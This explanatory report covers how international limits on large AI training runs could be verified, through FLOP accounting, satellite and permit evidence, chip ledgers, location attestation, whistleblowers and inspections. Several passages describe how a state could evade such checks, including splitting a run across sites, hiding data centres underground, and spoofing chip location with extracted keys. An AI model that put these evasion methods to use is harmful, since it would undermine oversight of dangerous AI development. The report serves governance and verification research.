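# Verifying large AI training runs: independent monitoring methods, treaty-controlled data and open data

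## What does it mean to verify a large AI training run?

Verifying an AI training run means checking whether the state or company behind it has followed agreed rules, such as a cap on the run's size or a duty to test the finished model. No treaty sets such rules today, but researchers have worked out in some detail how one state could check another's compliance. They borrow much of the method from nuclear arms control, where each side also wanted to confirm the other's compliance without revealing its own secrets.

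A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. For a language model, training consists mostly of predicting the next fragment of text (a token), measuring the error, and adjusting the parameters to reduce it, over trillions of tokens. A large run would take one chip thousands of years, so developers spread the work over thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of arithmetic. A very fast network links the chips because they must constantly exchange partial results. Such a cluster draws tens or hundreds of megawatts and runs for weeks or months. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing from public evidence.

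The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. There are two ways to work out the total:

- From the hardware: number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains × seconds.
- From the model: roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. (Each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition per token to make the guess, and about twice that to work out the correction.)

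Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 is a fairly well documented model of 2026. According to Lockwood's public notes on supercomputers, it has 35 billion active parameters (the ones used for any given token) and was trained on about 33.5 trillion tokens of text, using 8,192 chips at one site. From these figures, the second formula gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier who knows the chips, the dates and the model can calculate the total both ways and compare the answers. If the chips could have done ten times the arithmetic that the model needed, the developer has to account for the difference.

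### Why count FLOP at all?

The most capable models tend to come from the largest training runs. The *Summary* of verification mechanisms by MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, treats training compute (the computation used for training) as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. For example, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the newer flagship. That comparison counts only the final run. GPT-5 probably used more computation in total when the experiments that led up to it are included, so a treaty would have to specify whether it limits the final run or the total.

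A fixed limit also becomes outdated. Each year, more efficient algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability, and faster chips help more actors afford it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, is the most systematic treatment of the problem. It argues that no regime could hold back a given capability forever. Verification can still be used to monitor the newest and largest systems while others prepare defences.

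Of the inputs to a training run, FLOP is the one that a suspicious outsider has the best chance of counting, because it depends on AI chips, which are bulky, expensive and specialised. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that a supplier can withhold chips, that inspectors can measure what the chips are able to do, and that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. A few laws already use FLOP thresholds because FLOP is easier to count, though that doesn't make it a good measure of danger.

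### A run of 10^26 FLOP

It helps to have one example to carry through. Suppose an AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 90 days:

- 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP per chip
- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 3 × 10^21 FLOP per chip ≈ 32,000 chips
- 32,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 45 megawatts

The example assumes a chip roughly like the Nvidia H100, the standard data-centre GPU of 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed is near 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and the example assumes that it reaches 40% of that, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The 1.4 kilowatts cover the chip (about half of the total) plus its share of the server, network and cooling. Epoch AI puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, or about 50 megawatts for 32,000. The site uses a different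 chip, so this is only a loose check, but the example's 45 megawatts is about right. The same run would need fewer newer chips, which is why analysts convert chip counts to "H100-equivalents".

The example run would have been very large by 2024 standards. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model that year, on 16,384 H100s by Epoch AI's count, half as many as in the example's cluster. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Its successor Grok 4, from the same year, is the largest run on Epoch AI's list of key findings, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

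The largest runs of 2026 are probably well beyond that. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, some fifty times the example. This figure is extrapolated from the trend, not measured from any model. Hardware for a run of that size already exists. Epoch AI also puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the example's rate, a site of that size would do about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

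If all of Colossus 2 could work on one task, it would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about two days. Spread over 90 days, the same run would use 2% of the site. Baker and colleagues point out that verification often relies on random samples and estimates, which make small violations hard to tell from statistical noise. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore be quite hard to check at Colossus 2, but comparatively easy at a cluster of 32,000 chips. The problem gets worse with time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected that by the end of 2027 one Microsoft site would have capacity for over 225 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

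### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues take two terms from computer security. The *prover* is the state or company that must show it follows the rules, and the *verifier* is the state or body that checks. The prover starts by making a *declaration*, which reports the large clusters it owns and what it has used them for. A full declaration of a training run would include the training code and data, the finished model, intermediate results and figures on how heavily the chips were used. Much of that is the most valuable property an AI company has, so the scheme depends on technology that can check a great deal of information inside a sealed computer and release only a verdict.

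Checking the declaration then comes down to four questions, which the paper adapts from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites:

1. Is the declared work what the prover says it is? A prover might report that 32,000 chips spent the spring answering customers' questions when they were in fact training a new model. Most chips that can do one can do the other.
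2. Does the declared work meet the rules? A declaration can be honest and still describe a violation. A developer might openly list forbidden biological data among its training material and hope that nobody looks closely.
3. Do the known clusters do anything else? This is compute accounting: the declared work has to explain all the computation that the cluster could have done.
4. Are there hidden clusters? The question covers secret buildings and also large numbers of chips scattered over many ordinary ones.

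If the declared work complies and there is no undeclared work, then all large-scale work complies. Anyone trying to cheat needs only one way to evade the checks and will pick the easiest, so the regime is about as good as its weakest check. Excellent instruments inside every declared data centre would achieve little if a state could build another one unnoticed.

A prover could still evade detection by doing half of a forbidden run on unaccounted time in a known cluster and the other half at a hidden site, if each half is too small to trigger the check meant to catch it. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each check to trigger at half the limit as a buffer, so a limit of 10^26 FLOP would mean a threshold of 5 × 10^25 for each check. This closes the gap but causes more false alarms. It also requires more sensitive measurements, which are already difficult at the largest sites.

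Their scheme deliberately excludes small-scale work. It covers training runs that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they acknowledge that the practical threshold may have to be higher, perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips. A lower threshold would mean intruding on university clusters and eventually on home computers. Verification also cannot show whether the rule was worth having, since a verifier may establish beyond doubt that a run stayed under 10^26 FLOP even though the resulting model is dangerous. Verification does not include punishment either. The IAEA reports apparent nuclear violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and leaves the response to states.

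Baker and colleagues sort the methods for answering the four questions into six layers, ranging from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff. All of them produce data, and somebody has to decide who can see it.

### Who sees the data?

*Treaty-controlled data* is monitoring data that only the parties to an agreement, or its secretariat, may see and use. The confidential declarations just described would be an example, because only the verifier would receive a company's account of what its 32,000 chips did for 90 days.

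*Open-access data* is monitoring data that anyone may obtain, analyse and publish. Epoch AI's data-centre dataset is an example. The institute estimates the power capacity, location and construction dates of large AI sites from satellite images and building permits, and releases the files for free under a licence that allows reuse.

Treaty-controlled data differs from open data in who may use it, however it was collected. A photograph of a cooling plant is open if a commercial satellite company sells it to anyone, and restricted if two governments agree to keep it between themselves. Some parts of a declaration are also much more sensitive than others. Baker and colleagues argue that a list of clusters is much less sensitive than a record of what the clusters did, because a rival can benefit directly from a stolen model but hardly at all from an address. They concede that an enemy could use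 the address for targeting, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk.

That leaves three ways to set up a regime.

With *restricted data only*, all data goes to the parties or the secretariat. Provers can then risk revealing more, but the rest of the world has to trust the verdict. With *open data only*, anyone can repeat the analysis and no government can suppress an awkward finding. But no developer will publish its model and training data for this purpose, so the first two checks would have very little data to use, and verification would depend mostly on the search for hidden clusters. A *tiered mix* gives each group different data. For example, everyone might get site locations, the parties might get chip counts, and records of the work might go to a sealed computer. The particular danger of this compromise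 is inference by combination, in which someone learns a secret by joining pieces of data that are each harmless alone.

### Where the politics stands

The choice is hypothetical for now. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are talking about AI, but neither has publicly come close to proposing limits on training.

The current talks go back to President Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, after which Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). After President Xi came to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell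 the other. Trump ruled out slowing down, and *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) quotes him as saying that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up American technology while it was ahead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the aims of the dialogue, which included shared practice in testing advanced models and direct warnings of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". This was a new position for him, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

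Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Counting chips would not help much, since the size of a training run does not show whether an officer really made a decision.

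The incident channel, though modest, comes closer to verification. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A declaration system for training runs would need the same two steps. Triolo also thought the channel could stay useful in a crisis, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect the sensitive information passing through it.

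## What can outsiders learn from satellites, power data and public records?

The example cluster of 32,000 chips draws about 45 megawatts, and almost all of that power turns into heat that has to leave the building. A large AI data centre therefore needs a lot of outdoor machinery that a warehouse of the same size doesn't. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features its analysts look for together: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

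The Federation of American Scientists, a US research group better known for its work on nuclear weapons, has published a more detailed public guide, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. It examines two sites, one under construction in the United Arab Emirates and one operating in Memphis. The visible features of data centers vary widely. In hot countries the substation may be indoors, and Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside even though it can hold tens of thousands of chips. Ordinary satellite photographs also can't show the chips beneath the roof. The interior is easiest to see during construction, when the foundations may show how many rows of equipment the owner plans to install.

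### What the images cost and how often they come

| Source | Detail | How often | Price | Good for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentinel-2 (European Space Agency) | 10 m per pixel | About every 5 days | Free | Land clearing, new buildings |
| Google Earth | Often under 1 m | Irregular, often months old | Free | Stages of construction, substations |
| Commercial satellites (Airbus, Vantor) | 30–50 cm | Roughly daily if ordered, weather permitting | Hundreds to several thousand dollars per image | Generators, counting fans |

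According to the Federation of American Scientists, identifying most of the equipment requires images with a resolution of 50 cm or better, and seeing the small fans on an air-cooled chiller requires about 30 cm. The cost of these images limits monitoring more than satellite orbits do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of a large Chinese site in Inner Mongolia, draws on seven high-resolution images and has no entries between June 2025 and March 2026. A treaty body with a modest budget could buy images much more often.

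Even infrequent satellite images can show that a company has exaggerated what it has built. Khazna, the developer of the Emirati site at Ajman, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists found that the steelwork wasn't nearly complete until around August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a similar gap at Colossus 2 in Memphis, where imagery showed 350 megawatts of cooling and the claimed capacity was one gigawatt.

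Finding a site is harder than watching one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can pick out even very large data centres without a prior lead, because the buildings are too generic. Epoch AI's experience mostly supports this. Its analysts found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, by scanning the area for freshly cleared land and familiar-looking buildings, but only after a newspaper named the county.

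### Can anyone tell whether a site is running?

Outsiders can learn a limited amount from satellites, power data and public records. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged one building operational in June 2025 partly because some of its cooling fans had coloured streaks in a satellite image. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving fan blades leave these streaks. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above that building's cooling towers but not above those of a neighbouring building, where a crane was still standing. Epoch AI concluded that the second building was not yet running at full capacity.

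Thermal imagery should make this easier, since it records heat directly and works at night. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes images with 3.5-metre pixels that show which chillers and transformers are under load. SatVu sells these images, and it published the article in January, before launching its second satellite in March. Frequent coverage is still only planned. DataCentreNews UK reported that a future constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

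Radar satellites can take images through cloud, which would help over rainy regions where optical images often fail. They show the shape of structures but not their heat. The Federation of American Scientists lists both thermal and radar imagery as subjects for future research on data centres.

### From fans to chips at Google's Omaha site

Epoch AI has published its method for estimating computing capacity from a photograph. One example is a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska.

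1. **Count the cooling equipment.** The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across.
2. **Convert it to heat.** Epoch AI compared the size and number of fans with the rated capacity of hundreds of cooling products. Its model gives 210.5 megawatts for the seven towers, or about 30 each. A permit for the building offers a check: it lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which standard conversions turn into about 212 megawatts.
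3. **Work out the power of the computing equipment (IT power).** Lighting and power supplies also give off heat, so the model divides the cooling capacity by an overhead. That overhead lies somewhere between 1 and the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power, for which Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at Google. The building's IT power is therefore between about 175 and 210 megawatts.
4. **Divide by the power per chip.** For non-Nvidia hardware, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the network. If each chip were rated at 1 kilowatt, the building could run roughly 100,000 to 120,000 of them.
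5. **Convert to H100-equivalents.** Multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each, then divide by the peak speed of an H100.

Step 4 is the weak point because outsiders cannot see which chips a data center contains. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from what the company is thought to have bought about three months earlier. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* assumes a mix of four types of Google's own chips and estimates 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site.

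Going by product specifications, a power estimate could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI's model has done better in practice. It was almost exactly right in two checks against a known cooling capacity, and its other estimates were between 77% and 118% of the figures available for comparison. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data, so these checks were less demanding than a test on new data would be. Its broader analysis puts 80% of estimates of IT power within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

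Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors than any of the problems above. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Independent evidence helps catch such errors. For OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, figures for total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

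Converting megawatts to computing capacity adds more uncertainty. Dividing Epoch AI's published totals gives about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Omaha and about 480 at Horinger, which uses Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, lists 946 megawatts and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. (The site is still growing, and this total is lower than the 1.5 million given earlier.) A wrong guess about the chips could make the estimate wrong by a factor of two or more, even if the power figure were exact.

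The ratio of computing capacity to power also changes over time. Epoch AI expects Omaha's IT power to grow by about two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing capacity grows four and a half times. Most of the increase in capacity would come from better chips, but an outside observer would see only the new cooling.

For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, these margins of error are tolerable at a small site but far too wide at a large one. At Colossus 2, an error of up to a factor of 1.4 would put the true power anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 megawatts. The gap between the estimate and the lower figure is about six times the power of the example cluster.

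### Permits, power data and paper trails

In the United States, backup generators and gas turbines normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and power. These permits are most useful when compared with photographs. At xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, the company had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a flight over the site in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in an October image. This is a small case, but outsiders found the breach using evidence that anyone could check.

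Permits can also be misleading. In May 2026, Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 59 turbines with about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity at a plant in Southaven, Mississippi. The state had issued a permit for 41 generators with about 1.2 gigawatts. The permit covered permanent generators that nobody had installed yet, while the turbines on site were temporary ones that the regulator considered exempt, so the similar totals described different machines.

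Permits are also hard to find if you don't know whose name is on them. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that developers often hide behind obscure holding companies (Meta used one called Wildcat LLC), and that the United States has no downloadable public queue of data-centre projects. Many other countries publish far less than the United States does.

Electricity use is worth monitoring because data centres draw a high, steady load. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. It also notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could power a secret site without using the grid.

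Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same steady pattern of power use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. More importantly, utilities hold the detailed consumption records and rarely publish them for individual customers, so outsiders mostly get announcements of large new connections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024)Proposes monitoring energy through meters on the grid or data obtained by espionage, and neither source is open.

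Trade and company records are better at showing who has chips than where the chips are. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of AI chips that far exceed what a region's declared sites could use, but a country can avoid this check by making its own chips. Company reports occasionally give much more detail. Crusoe, which develops the Abilene site, published its power capacity and number of chips in a 2024 report. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had linked only 15% of them to a particular facility.

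Job advertisements have the least evidence behind them. Several vacancies for data-centre technicians in a remote town might be a useful lead. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, an online proposal modelled on anti-money-laundering systems, would combine such adverts with tenders, customs data and building permits, but its author calls the idea raw and took the list of possible sources from a chatbot. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty and verification proposals and found that six include satellites, while only two include monitoring where AI researchers work.

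### How complete are the open datasets?

Epoch AI's fast-growing dataset now covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that these sites had 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Most of them are in the United States. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centres below 100 megawatts, a group that would include the example cluster.

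*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of other countries. The researchers searched for data centre projects in 193 countries and found 775, spread across 123 of those countries. They wanted to know which governments could claim legal authority over data centres abroad through the companies that run them. They used news articles, government announcements and industry reports to record up to 26 variables for each project, including the year, the investment, the operator's nationality, and any delays or cancellations.

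Richardson and colleagues call the dataset a sample, not a census, and it has serious gaps as an inventory for verification. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, two years before publication, and the list mixes planned projects with finished ones. Chip counts were disclosed for few projects, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. They found no operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the investment.

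China is the biggest gap in the data. Chinese companies operate about 0% of the AI-related investment in the dataset, a figure that Richardson and colleagues think is probably too low because some governments deliberately underreport such projects. The figure is certainly far from the present situation. Epoch AI's satellite work covers Horinger and a site at Ulanqab with an estimated 221 megawatts of IT power. In countries that publish little, observers have to rely on imagery for much of the information that permits and press releases provide elsewhere.

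### Training, serving users or idle?

None of these sources can show what the chips are working on, because a switch from training to serving users need not change anything outside. In May 2026, Anthropic signed a contract for all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. This presumably changed the work inside a great deal without requiring any change to the building's exterior.

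When outsiders know what a site is for, somebody has usually told them. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the project, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users, with no current plans to train on them. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* cites the operator's own description as evidence that the Ulanqab site handles training, and identifies ByteDance only as a possible user. A treaty verifier could hardly rely on either kind of statement, since a prover with something to hide would lie.

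Cooling equipment also indicates only how much heat a site can handle, not how much it produces. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it covers typically average 60–80% of their capacity. At Colossus 2, the difference between 60% and 80% is about 190 megawatts, enough for four clusters of the example's size. Thermal images might narrow the range, and reliable energy data would let a verifier set an upper limit on the total FLOP. But Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations. A busy site would also look much the same whether it was serving a chatbot or doing work that a treaty prohibits.

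### How much weight should open sources get?

Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information as supplements, along with 13 other methods, and leave them out of their six layers of verification because they couldn't fully answer any of the four questions against a state determined to cheat. Such a state could put a data centre underground, underwater or inside a building disguised as another kind of facility, or spread the work over many small sites. Public evidence of a forbidden model's effects on the economy or on military power might also appear only after the harm.

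Koopmanschap and Barten make the best case for giving satellites more weight. They argue that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, and only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have these. They also cite a test in which an image classifier by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Satellites also don't need a state's permission to observe its territory, whereas drones need access to its airspace.

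That would put the example cluster comfortably within range, but only if it stood in one place and nobody tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, and that with active concealment nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A method that detects every site in a small test could also still produce many false alarms when used to search a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists still regards automated searches as mostly conceptual.

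Much of the disagreement depends on what the treaty would limit. Wasil and colleagues treat remote sensing as a verification method in its own right for finding unauthorised data centres, but not for finding unauthorised training runs. If the treaty banned building sites above 500 megawatts, satellites could do most of the checking, and anyone could repeat it. If it capped training runs instead, open sources could help with the fourth question, about hidden clusters, but would contribute very little to the other three, so "supplement" seems the right word for them in that case.

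A supplementary monitoring method can still make cheating harder and riskier. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that avoids detection by satellites by building underwater. It may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do this, and each person involved is another potential whistleblower.

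## How could hidden chips and clusters be found?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips instead of hunting for secret data centres, in large part because there are far fewer places to get chips than places to put them. A state that hides a building from satellites still has to fill it with chips, so a verifier can watch the supply near its source. Chips are also closer than buildings to the activity that a treaty would regulate.

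Distributed training, in which several sites train one model over long-distance links, strengthens the case for a complete list of chips. Scher and Thiergart think that verifiers may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. At the example cluster's 1.4 kilowatts per chip, such a site would draw about 7 megawatts, which is below the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable. Seven of these sites would hold 35,000 chips, slightly more than the example cluster, though the slower links would add some training time. An analyst looking at satellite images might never notice any of the sites, but an inspector with a complete list of chips would notice that 35,000 were missing.

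### Following a chip from factory to scrapyard

For new chips, the simplest system is a ledger. Inspectors at the factory record each chip's serial number and follow the shipment to a declared site. There they count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure none of them leave. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start this immediately, since it needs no new technology, but states would have to let them in. The ledger also has to record when chips break, and inspectors would need to see the broken ones destroyed. Otherwise a prover could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere.

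Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a country declares 3.2 million chips and secretly moves 32,000 of them, or 1%, to a hidden cluster. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The sample has to grow as the missing share shrinks. If the same 32,000 chips were missing from 32 million, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance of detection. Some chips will be absent for innocent reasons, such as repairs, so a single missing chip would justify questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

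Inspecting selected chips only works if the prover has no time to bring missing chips back after learning which ones the inspectors want to see. Gregory Allen, a specialist in chip export controls, gave evidence to the US House science committee suggesting that companies can defeat serial-number checks announced in advance.

Location attestation could replace many of these visits. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages with a signature that anyone can check but nobody can forge. A server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, such a chip can't be in Beijing, roughly 4,500 kilometres away,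 because the round trip would take at least 30 milliseconds. A late reply proves little, since a congested network can also cause one. Using several servers narrows down the location, but the estimate can stay rough enough to keep the exact address private.

Anyone who extracts the chip's key can put it into another device near the server, which will then send correct replies on time while the chip works elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem and expect that chips would need better protection against tampering. The method also requires new chips, or a second processor added next to each old one. Random visits would still help check whether a chip is really where its replies indicate.

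### Chips that have already gone missing

A ledger that starts at the factory doesn't cover chips that left years ago. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, includes an appendix on locating existing chips and bringing them under monitoring. To do this, the verifier needs a starting inventory, and outsiders don't have a good one for China.

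ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates of China's total computing capacity. One adds up the chips that China could have obtained from all sources, and the other works backwards from the computing capacity that Chinese models need. Both come to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Their agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within about a factor of ten, mainly because of smuggling and the unknown amount of capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

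Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence). Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, close to the lower end of that range. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing capacity and enough for 20 clusters of the example's size. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. CNAS also collected press reports of individual deals, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Some sellers relabelled their shipments as tea or toys.

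Trade records show some of this traffic. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or around 270 chips at the $50,000 per chip implied by the order that CNAS describes. That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's lowest estimate. C4ADS was tracing routes rather than trying to count every chip, but a verifier who relied on customs data for a total would get a figure that was far too low.

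Many smuggled chips probably run in ordinary Chinese data centres, and a Chinese government that signed a treaty could declare them. But the other side couldn't tell whether it had declared them all. If the true number were 660,000 and China declared 600,000, the remaining 60,000 would be enough for nearly two example clusters, and well within the margin of error of every public estimate.

### People who know

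A hidden cluster also needs staff. Meta credited more than 500 people in its paper on the Llama 3 models, and DeepSeek credited about 200 in its report on V3. Not all of them would have known enough to expose a secret project, since such lists can include people who labelled data or handled legal work. But the lists usually leave out electricians and guards.

A leak becomes more likely as more people know about a hidden cluster. If each insider had an independent 0.5% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talked that year would be 92% with 500 insiders, 63% with 200 and 10% with 20. The 0.5% is purely illustrative, and real insiders aren't independent, because a state would choose loyal people and tell each of them as little as possible.

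Baker and colleagues build three of their six layers of verification on people:

- **Whistleblower programmes** let staff report violations confidentially to the verifier, with protection and perhaps a reward. They are ready to use and can cover all four of the questions a verifier has to answer, including whether there are hidden clusters. How well they work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The state that an informant reports on may also be the state that the informant lives in, so protection from that government has to be part of the design.
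- **Interviews** allow a verifier to question staff separately and compare their answers. An engineer, an electrician and a purchasing manager would all have to give compatible accounts of where 32,000 chips went. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.
- **National intelligence** covers informants recruited abroad, intercepted communications and break-ins to computer systems. A state may be able to do this without anyone's permission. However, it is more adversarial than the other two, and third parties have a harder time checking the results.

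These methods need relatively little preparation, which is an advantage while many of the hardware methods remain unbuilt. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. An absence of whistleblowers could mean that there is no violation, or that everyone involved is too frightened to come forward.

Advances in AI could help or hinder the use of human informants. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that informants will become more important because AI will make technical spying cheap, flood the world with disinformation and possibly weaken the security of electronic communications. It also notes that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where an intelligence officer will operate, which would make meeting informants more dangerous.

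Automated AI research is a bigger problem for all three methods. If AI systems did most of the work, a secret project might need 20 researchers instead of 200, and in the calculation above the yearly chance of a leak would fall from 63% to 10%. People would still have to build and maintain the data centre, but they would know less about what it was for. The scarcity of expertise would also matter less once the models had much of the know-how. That would weaken the argument, made in the discussion of MIRI's reply to the objection that states would simply cheat, that few people know how to develop frontier AI and many of them would face social pressure not to join a secret effort.

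*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calls for faster work on verification technology, with prize competitions, hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. Investing early in verification hardware makes sense if hidden projects will need fewer people.

### Inspecting a suspected site

Routine inspections cover declared sites. Inspectors count chips, check cameras and compare what they find with the ledger, either on a schedule or at random times within agreed rules. In a challenge inspection, one party acts on a suspicion by demanding access, at short notice, to a place that another party may never have declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to request such inspections.

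Several kinds of evidence could trigger a challenge inspection of a suspected AI site. Chips chosen for a spot check might be missing from a declared data centre, or a batch might stop responding to location checks. Imports might exceed what declared sites can use, a warehouse might draw a steady 45 megawatts, or an insider might name an address. Most of these have innocent explanations (the warehouse could be a cryptocurrency mine), but two separate leads to the same building would make a much stronger case for an inspection.

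Inspectors have a simpler task at an undeclared site than at a declared one. If the treaty requires states to declare all large clusters, finding thousands of unlisted AI chips proves a violation, and inspectors don't need to see the code or the model. That should make access somewhat easier to negotiate, although a state may have military secrets in the same building.

A suspected state may also refuse access. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, and that other states could presume the refusing state was hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Speed still matters because lorries can take the servers away while diplomats argue about access, though the cooling plant and power lines will stay behind and be hard to explain.

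### How much could a state hide?

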